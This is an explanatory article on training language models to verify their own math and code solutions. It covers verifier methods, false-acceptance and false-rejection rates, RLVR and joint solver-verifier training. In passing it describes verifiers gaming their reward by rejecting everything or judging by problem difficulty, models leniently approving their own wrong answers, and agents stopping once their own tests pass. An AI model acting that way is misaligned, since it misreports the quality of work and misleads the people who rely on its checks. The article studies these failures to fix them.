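# Training language models to be reliable verifiers of their own solutions

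## What is self-verification, and why does it need training?

Self-verification means having a language model judge whether its own solution is correct. Given a math or programming problem, a model nearly always produces something that reads like a solution, and its wrong solutions read much like its right ones. When asked to check a wrong solution, the model sometimes finds the mistake and sometimes approves it. Developers can train this checking directly, much as they train problem-solving.

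A solver, which many papers call the "generator", writes a solution to a problem. A verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns a verdict, which may be "correct", "incorrect" or a score. The two roles can be filled by different models, but in self-verification one model fills both, usually checking its solution in a separate prompt. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 openly available models in both roles. They told each verifier to act as a teacher grading a student's answer and to reason step by step before giving a verdict, including when the answer was its own.

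Some models also check themselves in the middle of an answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. But these phrases are weak evidence of a real check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such passages had little influence on the final answer.

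Suppose one pump fills a tank in three hours, another fills it in six, and the question is how long they take together. A plausible wrong solution averages the two times and answers four and a half hours. The right verdict is "incorrect", and a useful verifier would add a critique, a written account of what is wrong and where. It might point out that the answer can't be right because the faster pump alone needs only three hours. It might then explain that the solution should add the rates instead of averaging the times. The pumps fill a third and a sixth of the tank per hour, which adds up to half a tank per hour, so together they take two hours.

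The opening of that critique rejects the answer without solving the problem. Shortcuts like this are why people often expect checking to be easier than solving. It clearly is for some tasks, such as Sudoku, where filling in a grid can take a long search but checking a full one takes a single pass over the rows, columns and boxes. But to check an answer about an obscure fact, a model needs much the same knowledge as to give it. A verifier may also fail to use a shortcut that exists. If it solves the pump problem again, it may average the times again, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. They took answers they knew were wrong, hid them from the model and had it solve the questions from scratch. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

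### What a verdict is for

The simplest use of a verdict is to choose among samples. A language model gives different answers on different attempts, so a developer can sample N solutions to one problem and keep the one the verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-N. A similar method is to keep sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists 42 approaches to building verifiers for such methods. Some verifiers score only the final answer, while others score each step of the reasoning.

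A verdict can also guide revision. In a verify-and-refine loop, the verifier criticises a solution, the solver rewrites it, and the two repeat these steps. If the verifier approves a wrong answer, the solver has no reason to change it. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds with small open models. Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved by the verifier, and only 1.5–5.9% ended up right. Software agents have a similar problem when they write tests for their own code and stop once those tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a piece of software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests barely predicted passing the hidden ones.

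Finally, a verdict can serve as a reward in training, so that the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier approves. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hard2Verify* that training involves far too many sampled answers for people to grade. Training this way on open-ended problems such as proofs therefore requires an automated verifier. This is the most demanding use, because the verifier's errors affect what the model learns.

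### Labels, checkers and reinforcement learning

Training a verifier requires examples of right and wrong solutions, each with a correctness label, which is a mark from outside the model that records whether the solution is right. Human experts can supply labels, but they are slow and expensive, so most research relies on automatic checkers. An answer matcher compares the final answer with a reference solution known to be correct. A test suite runs a program and checks its output. A formal proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof in a formal language follows from the rules.

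Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and gives the example of a matcher that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of some 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Test suites tend to err in the other direction and pass programs that fail on untested inputs. Even a formal proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Still, these programs are fast, take little compute, and do not share the solver's patterns of reasoning.

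Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training on the scores that such checkers give. The term comes from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model. The model samples several answers to a prompt, the checker scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common algorithm for that adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each answer against the other answers to the same prompt:

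adjusted reward = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

The spread is the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the spread is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an adjusted reward of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

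The same procedure can train a model as a solver or a verifier. To train a solver, the developer gives the model a problem and rewards an answer that matches the reference. To train a verifier, as Chen and colleagues do, the developer gives the model a problem and a solution whose label is known, and rewards a verdict that matches the label. The prompt leaves out the reference solution, so the model has to learn to judge without an answer key, as it will have to after training.

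### Why "reliable" takes two numbers

A verifier can pass a wrong solution (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). A single accuracy figure combines these errors and can be very misleading.

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are right. A verifier passes 90% of the right ones (54) and 40% of the wrong ones (16), so 54 of the 70 solutions it passes, or 77%, are right. A user who accepts only what the verifier passes is better off than one who accepts everything. If training cuts the false acceptance rate from 40% to 20%, the verifier passes 62 solutions, and 87% of them are right. The table compares these two cases with a verifier that always outputs "correct" and a stricter one that fails half of the right solutions.

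| Verifier | Right solutions passed (of 60) | Wrong solutions passed (of 40) | Accuracy of verdicts | Share of passed solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of right, 40% of wrong | 54 | 16 | 78% | 77% |
| Passes 90% of right, 20% of wrong | 54 | 8 | 86% | 87% |
| Always outputs "correct" | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Passes 50% of right, 20% of wrong | 30 | 8 | 62% | 79% |

The verifier that always outputs "correct" is 60% accurate but useless, because the solutions it passes are no better than the ones it received. The strict verifier is only two points more accurate, yet 79% of the solutions it passes are right. Lu and colleagues therefore measure verifier gain, the share of passed solutions that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. The gains in the table are 17, 27, 0 and 19 points. Verifier gain predicted fairly well how much real solvers improved when the researchers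 resampled solutions until the verifier accepted one, and the match grew closer as they allowed more attempts.

A verdict of "correct" multiplies the odds that a solution is right by the ratio of the verifier's pass rate on right solutions to its pass rate on wrong ones. In the first row, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the ratio is 90 to 40, or 2.25. After a pass, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance that the solution is right. The same verifier is much less useful on hard problems. If only 10 of the 100 solutions are right, it passes 9 right ones and 36 wrong ones, so four out of five accepted solutions are wrong even though its error rates have not changed.

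A verifier that rejects every solution has no false acceptances, so a false-acceptance rate of zero does not make a verifier reliable either. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs written by language models, contains cases close to this extreme. On one type of task, the program written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had a false-acceptance rate of 0.0% on attempts to cheat it, but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. In a system that resamples, false rejections waste computing time and lower the share of good solutions among those that pass. In a verify-and-refine loop, they can lead the solver to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

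### Why prompting is not enough

Models that simply follow a prompt to act as verifiers pass too many wrong solutions. Getting better at solving does not reliably cure this.

The six models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. Those were small models working on medical images, an especially difficult case, but much stronger models can be lenient too. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96.4% of valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of invalid ones. Leniency is common but not universal. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step of a mathematical solution as correct, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did well on both right and wrong steps. Gupta and Joshi mention a specialised mathematics verifier that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

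Models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than those of other models. Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without naming the model that wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each error was to spot, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical image questions, found the effect in larger commercial models too, with GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen each doing worst when judging their own outputs. Repeating the check has limited benefit because a solver and a verifier can share blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of the particular answer, and under that model some wrong answers will get through however often the same verifier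 checks them.

A developer could use a different model as the verifier. Lu and colleagues recommend this because they found that verification worked best across model families and that gains shrank as solver and verifier became more alike. But the second model would still be a prompted judge, and V and colleagues report that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning tests. A developer who already has the strongest model available also has no stronger one to use as the verifier. Waiting for models to improve may not help either, since Lu and colleagues found that in two Qwen families the training that made the models better solvers also made them more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

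The remaining option is to train the judgement itself, which depends on having labels. Labels are plentiful in school and competition mathematics, programming and formal logic, where a program can tell right from wrong. But a good verifier is most needed where no such program exists, as with a diagnosis, a long argument in prose or a piece of research. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers are already extending RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, using written scoring guides and model judges instead of an exact checker. It is far from obvious that a model that has learned to judge solutions with known answers will also judge well when nobody knows the answer.

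## How is a verifier trained from correctness labels?

When an automatic checker exists, developers can build a training set for a verifier without human grading. They sample many solutions to each problem from a solver, run the checker on each solution to get a correctness label, and train a model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. The best-known methods since 2021 all follow these steps and differ mainly in which solutions they train on and in the form of the verdict, which can be a bare number or a word at the end of a written argument.

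### Sample, label, train

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI gave the method its modern form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Language models of the time did badly on them. Extrapolating from GPT-3, the researchers estimated that a model with ordinary training would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. They instead proposed sampling many solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick the best one.

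"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first fine-tunes a GPT-3 model, continuing its training on a smaller set of worked solutions. It stops after two passes over the data because longer training makes the model's samples too similar, and a verifier needs to learn from varied solutions. It then samples 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, about 750,000 in all, and labels each by whether its final answer is correct. The verifier is trained on these labelled solutions for a single pass.

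The verifier was another GPT-3 model with a scalar head, a small added component that outputs one number. After each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token for the verdict and added two learned numbers that scale and shift its score to give an estimate of the probability that the solution is right. Training reduced the squared difference between this estimate and the label, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The verifier made an estimate after every token of the solution. This was harder to learn than a single estimate at the end but worked better, perhaps because it encouraged the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answers.

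Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier to predict the next token of worked solutions as well as to judge them, and this worked better than training on verdicts alone. The verifier also did slightly better when it started from the solver's weights than when it started from the original GPT-3 model. They suspect that a verifier familiar with the solver's writing can better tell its good solutions from its bad ones. They kept the two models separate to stop the solver from overfitting, but noted that one model could in principle both solve problems and verify solutions.

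At test time, the researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver without one. But verifiers trained on too few problems did not help. Results also got worse once the 6-billion-parameter verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. The researchers took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking thoroughly.

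A verifier can also learn the checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based matchers accept a math answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognise only 86–93% of right answers. On general science questions, they recognise 35–58%. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes one cause in Math-Verify, a matcher that several projects in this section use. When the program hits an internal error, it returns "false", as it does for a wrong answer. Training on such labels penalises a verifier for passing right solutions in unusual notation. A matcher can also label a solution with faulty reasoning as correct, because it compares only the answers.

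### Learning from wrong solutions

A solver can also learn from its own samples. In a 2022 method called STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), the model attempts a set of problems, the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and the cycle repeats. STaR discards the wrong attempts, which are often the majority on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps them as training data for a verifier. In each of three rounds, it samples 16 solutions per problem, adds the correct ones to the solver's training set, and adds all of them to the verifier's.

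They trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that people more often use to teach models which of two answers a human prefers. Each training example here pairs a right solution with a wrong one to the same problem. A problem with 6 right and 10 wrong samples gives up to 60 pairs. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(right) − r(wrong)), where r(solution) = β × log(V(solution) ÷ R(solution))

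V is the probability that the verifier assigns to the full text of the solution, and R is the probability under a frozen reference model. The constant β controls how close the verifier stays to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio V/R for the right solution increases relative to V/R for the wrong one. After training, V itself is the score used to rank solutions.

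Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On math problems, accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than with STaR-style training or with a verifier trained on samples from a fixed solver. On programming problems, the gain was 4 to 12 points. The 7-billion-parameter system beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K. Repeated rounds worked better than a single round with the same total of 48 samples per problem. As the solver improves, its wrong solutions become more convincing, so the verifier trains on harder examples.

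It is less clear that DPO is the best way to use the pairs. In this study, a classifier like that of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same data, could not search effectively through more than four candidates on GSM8K. But the researchers trained all the models with a lightweight method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. A later study co-written by Hosseini found that a yes-or-no verifier did about as well as a classifier and better than a verifier trained with DPO. The DPO verifier's ability to solve problems also began to decline after a small number of training updates, even as its ranking improved, which matters if one model is to both solve problems and verify solutions.

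### Reasoning before the verdict

The later study, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), drops the scalar head and has the verifier answer in words. The prompt contains the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training makes "Yes" the likely next token after a correct solution and "No" after a wrong one. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes". The method is called GenRM, for "generative reward model".

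Because the verdict is now ordinary text, the same model can train on verdicts and solutions with a single kind of loss:

total loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on writing right solutions

On GSM8K, a λ of about one quarter gave the best results. Some training on solving problems improved the verdicts, but too much made them worse.

Verifiers that gave a one-word verdict did only as well as a classifier, or slightly better. The larger gains came from having the verifier write a rationale, a step-by-step check of the solution, before answering "Yes" or "No". Training it to do this requires example rationales. One way to get them is to ask a model to check solutions step by step and keep the rationales whose verdict matches the label. Many poor rationales will survive this filter, because a model that guesses between two verdicts will be right half the time.

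Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model see a reference solution as it wrote each rationale, using any solution that reached the right final answer. Comparing the two solutions makes it easier for the model to find the step that went wrong. The researchers kept the rationales whose verdict matched the label and dropped any solution for which at least half of the rationales contradicted the label, since the label itself might be wrong. They left the reference solution out of the verifier's training data, so the verifier learned to write similar checks without it. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales, so the method did not need a stronger model or human writers.

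A single rationale can contain errors of its own. When using the verifier, the researchers sampled 32 rationales for each solution and averaged the scores:

score = (1/32) × sum over the 32 rationales of P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale)

A classifier gives a solution the same score every time, so running it again doesn't improve accuracy. The reasoning verifier gets more accurate as it samples more rationales, and with two samples it was already more accurate than with only its most likely rationale.

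One GSM8K problem shows how the rationales can help. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off those two as a bundle. One solution left out the "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier worked out the bundle price, found the error and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

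On GSM8K as a whole, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the test problems with one attempt each, and 93.4% when the verifier chose among 16 solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier trained only on grade-school problems on harder ones. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions, and it matched the classifier's best result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The table gives results for the mathematics subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, again with training only on grade-school problems.

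| MMLU subject | One solution | Classifier chooses | Reasoning verifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any trained verifier choose among several solutions. On abstract algebra, the classifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained. But the advantage of reasoning over the classifier grows with difficulty, from half a point in elementary mathematics to 3.5 points in abstract algebra, which is some evidence that written checks generalize better to unfamiliar material.

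In these results, small Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, judged solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, so they were not yet verifying their own solutions. Despite their smaller size, the trained Gemma models judged better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when it was only prompted and had the same 32 votes, which shows how much the training contributed. The study came closest to self-verification on two artificial tasks, one of which was sorting words alphabetically. In these tasks, one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the solutions and another copy learned to judge them. A program could write flawless rationales for these tasks, and the trained verifier came close to picking solutions as well as a perfect judge would, even on longer lists than it had trained on.

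### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Reinforcement learning can train a verifier without the good rationales that imitation learning requires. The model can write any reasoning before its verdict, and its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the correctness label and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the verifier judges the wrong solution to the pump problem eight times and outputs "incorrect" three times. GRPO then makes all the text that led to those three verdicts more likely and the text that led to the other five less likely. No one has to mark which sentences in the reasoning were useful.

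In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. This model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a copy of the model to judge the solutions, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of reward to train a model that also keeps learning to solve problems.

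The researchers tested the verifier on solutions to the AIME, an American math competition in which every answer is a whole number. Its accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 62.5% to 94.5% as it learned to write longer checks, and a majority vote over 64 verdicts raised it to 97.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the 2024 exam to choose which version of the model to keep. On the 2025 exam, which they did not use for that choice, repeated verdicts reached 96.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to act as a verifier, scored 80.9% on the 2024 exam and 75.3% on the 2025 exam.

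The untrained model's starting accuracy of 62.5% was no better than that of a verifier that always output "correct". Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that the same solver gets 67.0% of its attempts at the 2024 exam right, so such a verifier would have been right about two thirds of the time. Heimdall's high scores on other solvers need similar caution. It gave the right verdict on 90.1% of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini solved most of the problems, so a verifier that accepted all of its solutions would also have scored well.

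The trained verifier went through the solution step by step and also tested conclusions against the conditions in the problem, for instance by working out an early term of a sequence to see whether a general formula held. Such tests resemble noticing that two pumps together cannot take longer than the faster one alone.

Shi and Jin also used the verdicts to choose answers. They grouped solutions by final answer and gave each answer the score

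score = mean verdict − α × ln(NM) ÷ (nM + 1)

N is the number of solutions, M is the number of verdicts on each, n is the number of solutions that reached the answer, and α is 0.1. The second term penalises answers that few solutions reached. With 16 solutions and one verdict on each, it lowers the score of an answer that appears once by about 0.14, and that of an answer that appears eight times by 0.03. This makes a lone wrong solution that the verifier accepts less likely to win. The rule is called pessimistic verification.

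On the 2025 exam, the solver was right 54.2% of the time on a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer levelled off at 70% as more solutions were sampled. With pessimistic verification, accuracy reached 83.3% for 256 solutions, while a perfect verifier would have reached 93.3%. The exam has only 30 problems, so this gap is three problems. On each of them, the solver found the right answer once in 256 attempts and the verifier missed it. All three involved spatial reasoning, a weakness of the underlying model, so training the model to judge correctness had not made up for knowledge it lacked.

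In a smaller test, the same solver wrote proofs for ten Olympiad problems that had no single answer to match, and experts graded both the proofs and Heimdall's verdicts. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. This is encouraging for a model trained only on final answers, but ten proofs is a very small sample, and the researchers left out geometry.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already attempt a check. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to start from base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had not learned to follow instructions. When asked to judge a solution, these models repeated the prompt or copied the solution, so there was almost nothing to reward. The researchers first had to fine-tune them on written critiques, which they produced with reference solutions and filtered by verdict, much as Zhang and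 colleagues had. Reinforcement learning then added a modest gain. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, majority voting over 16 solutions got 55.7% of test problems right. Weighting the votes with the verifier gave 55.5% after fine-tuning and 58.2% after reinforcement learning.

### Is a written verdict worth its cost?

A classifier reads a solution once and outputs a number, while a verifier like Heimdall writes a long chain of reasoning for every verdict, using computing time that could have gone into sampling more solutions. Montgomery and colleagues measured this trade-off with a classifier of only 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on solutions from ten different models to score right solutions above wrong ones. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME problem with the classifier took 2% of the computing time needed to write them. Getting one verdict from Heimdall on each solution took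 over 50% more computing time than writing them, and nearly 76 times as much as the classifier.

On the 2025 AIME, with 32 solutions per problem, the classifier's highest-scoring answer was correct 60.8% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 66.6% of the time. Combining the scores with the vote through a version of pessimistic verification was correct 69.1% of the time. With a modest compute budget, this combination was more accurate than Heimdall, a reasoning verifier, because it could use nearly all its compute to generate solutions, and no verifier can pick a correct answer that the solver never found. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem, slightly more than it takes to generate 32 solutions, additional solutions helped less and less, and Heimdall was more accurate.

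Written verdicts therefore make most sense when a developer has spare computing power or when majority voting does not work, as with programs and proofs, where two correct solutions rarely look the same. A written verdict can also include what the solver should fix, which a score cannot.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A verifier can earn a high reward without reading the solution carefully if the training data allow a guess that is usually right. In the simplest case, which Yang and colleagues encountered, most solutions have the same label. About 75% of the solutions in their training data were wrong, and under reinforcement learning the verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers fixed this.

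The arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that the verifier passes a right solution and q the chance that it passes a wrong one. If a share s of the training solutions is right, the average reward is

s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

When s is 0.25, a verifier that rejects everything earns 0.75. One that passes 60% of right solutions (p = 0.6) and 20% of wrong ones (q = 0.2) also earns 0.75, so its skill brings no advantage. When s is 0.5, the average reward becomes ½ × (1 + p − q). Any constant verdict then earns 0.5, the skilled verifier earns 0.7, and a verifier can earn more only by widening the gap between p and q. A theoretical analysis in *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a solver and a verifier side by side, concludes that using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions amounts to training the verifier to prefer right solutions over wrong ones, much as the pairs in V-STaR do explicitly.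 Zhang and colleagues also trained all their verifiers on an even mix.

A verifier trained on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions tends to give scores that suit that mix. On problems where the solver gets only one in ten solutions right, a solution with a score of 0.9 has about a 50% chance of being correct, because correct solutions are rarer there than in the training data. This does not affect choosing the best of several solutions to one problem, since their order stays the same, but it matters a lot to anyone who uses a fixed cutoff to decide which solutions to trust.

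Even when a dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a verifier can learn a subtler shortcut, which is to judge the difficulty of the problem instead of the quality of the solution. For example, a dataset might have 100 problems with 16 solutions each. All the solutions are right on 30 easy problems, all are wrong on 30 hard ones, and half are right on the other 40. A verifier that passes everything on the easy problems, fails everything on the hard ones, and guesses on the rest will match the label 80% of the time. But it is useless for best-of-N, because it gives all the solutions to a problem about the same score.

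Shi and Jin removed the problems that reward judging by difficulty, meaning those whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. In the imagined dataset, only the 40 mixed problems would remain, and judging by difficulty would do no better than a coin flip. Heimdall did worse when trained without this filter, and the gap widened as training went on. With the filter, verdict errors did not simply follow difficulty. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

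Montgomery and colleagues used the same rule for their classifier, reasoning that a group of solutions that are all correct or all incorrect contains nothing to learn from. The rule does not fully remove the shortcut of judging by a problem's difficulty. A problem with 15 correct solutions out of 16 stays in, and a verifier can still do well on it by accepting every solution. Training on pairs, as in V-STaR, goes further because both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so difficulty cannot help tell them apart. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect produce no pairs.

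Both approaches give the verifier no practice on problems that are too hard for the solver, where every sampled solution is wrong. Sampling more solutions recovers some of these problems, because a problem with no correct solution among 16 attempts may have a few among 200. On the rest, the verifier's performance depends on how well it generalises from problems the solver can at least sometimes solve.

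### What the label cannot teach

The label records only whether the solution is right or wrong, not whether the reasons in the verifier's rationale are true. For example, a verifier might reject the four-and-a-half-hour answer to the pump problem, claiming that the solution should have multiplied the two times. That reason is wrong, but the verdict matches the label, so the verifier receives the same full reward as it would for a sound critique, and training makes the bad reasoning more likely along with the verdict.

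Filtering written rationales by their verdicts has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues kept only critiques that reached the right verdict, and the model that wrote them could see the reference solution. People who checked a random sample of 30 critiques still judged only about 77–80% to be accurate. This small sample suggests that roughly one in five training examples taught the verifier to support a correct verdict with bad reasoning.

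Labels based on final answers can penalize a verifier for a good check. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that reached the right answer with a faulty explanation. Their verifier reasonably gave it a low score, but the label counts this as a false rejection. *FAPO* (2025) found that right answers with flawed reasoning persisted throughout a solver's reinforcement learning. Shi and Jin avoid the conflict by prompting the verifier during training to judge only whether the final answer is correct, but this gives it no reason to reject a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

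A right verdict with a bad reason may do no harm when a verifier only chooses among solutions, but in a verify-and-refine loop the solver has to act on the reason. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tested such a loop on hard math problems with Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier. Training the verifier with reinforcement learning on the verdict alone improved the final answers only marginally over an untrained verifier. They argue that correctness labels can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong but not where a plausible one fails, for example at a missed boundary case or a lemma used outside its conditions. Teaching it to find the flaw requires a training signal for the critique as well as the verdict.

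## How are solving and judging trained together in one model?

Heimdall and most earlier verifiers learned from solutions written by a fixed solver. A developer already running RLVR can instead train one model to solve and judge at the same time. RLVR already produces the labeled data this requires, because at every step the model writes new solutions and an automatic checker labels them. Joint training uses each label twice, first to reward the solution, as in plain RLVR, and then to reward the model's verdict on that solution.

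### One label, two rewards

Once the checker has labelled the solutions, a template puts a problem and one of its solutions into a new prompt and asks whether the solution is correct. The model writes a check and a verdict, and a match with the label earns the reward, as it did for Heimdall. In the pump problem, the answer of four and a half hours earns nothing as a solution, but a verdict of "incorrect" on it earns the full reward. The training algorithm updates the model on both kinds of text to increase

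total = average reward for solutions + λ × average reward for verdicts

where λ sets how much judging counts. Nobody has to collect extra labels, but the model has to write more. With k solutions per problem and m verdicts on each, it writes k × (1 + m) texts instead of k. One verdict on each of eight solutions doubles the number of texts from 8 to 16. The verdicts are usually shorter, though. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, found that their two trained models used 24% and 35% as many tokens for checking as for solving.

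In all the designs below, the label comes from a checker outside the model. Using the model's own verdicts as the reward is riskier, since the model could increase its reward by judging more leniently.

### Keeping up with a changing solver

As a solver improves, it stops making some mistakes and starts making others, so a verifier trained on its old solutions practices on errors the solver may no longer make. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, tested how much this matters with their joint training method, RISE. In one version, the model judged solutions it had just written, and in a second, it judged the same number of solutions collected earlier from a model that had finished plain RLVR. The two versions solved problems about equally well, but the second was much worse at judging its own solutions. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found the same pattern in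 programming when they collected the solutions from the untrained model.

An outside verifier can also be less accurate at judging a solver that has been trained. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how closely the scores of an openly available 8-billion-parameter verifier tracked correctness on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The correlation was 0.45 and 0.42 for two ordinary models but 0.375 for the solver they had trained. Part of that drop may come from the trained solver's high accuracy, because correlations tend to shrink when nearly all the solutions are right. But when the verifier chose among 16 solutions from the trained solver, it also did worse than a majority vote.

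A verifier can keep up with the solver without sharing its weights. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained a separate verifier on solutions saved from the same reinforcement learning run, and it was about as accurate as their joint model. Training the verifier on the solver's recent work seems to matter most. Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep a buffer of solutions from the last 60 training steps. Judging accuracy was less stable with a 20-step window and lower late in training with windows longer than 60 steps, but the differences were small.

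### What the judging scores measure

RISE scores solutions and judgments on the same scale. The checker gives a solution 1 if its final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if the answer is not in the required format. The judging prompt includes these rules, and the model has to predict the solution's score. A correct prediction earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and an unreadable one −1. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with PPO on 8,523 competition problems, adding one judging prompt for every eight solving prompts. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Judges" is the share of a model's own solutions that it scored correctly.

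| Model size (parameters) | Plain RLVR, solves | Plain RLVR, judges | RISE, solves | RISE, judges | Verifier that rejects every RISE solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 74.5% | up to 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 74.3% | up to 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 69.2% | up to 57.1% |

The last column is 100% minus RISE's solving accuracy. It is an upper limit because RISE's verifier must also distinguish wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

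After plain RLVR, each model judged correctly only slightly more often than it solved correctly, as expected if it approved almost everything. RISE corrected this leniency, but the smallest model's average judging accuracy was no better than rejecting every solution would have achieved. Its 47.7-point gain therefore mostly reflects more frequent rejection. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 2.9% of problems and judged 85.0% of its attempts correctly, while constant rejection could have reached 97.1%. Its judging skill is clearer on MATH500, where it solved 54.6% and judged 75.9% correctly. The 7-billion-parameter model beat constant rejection by at least 12 points on average.

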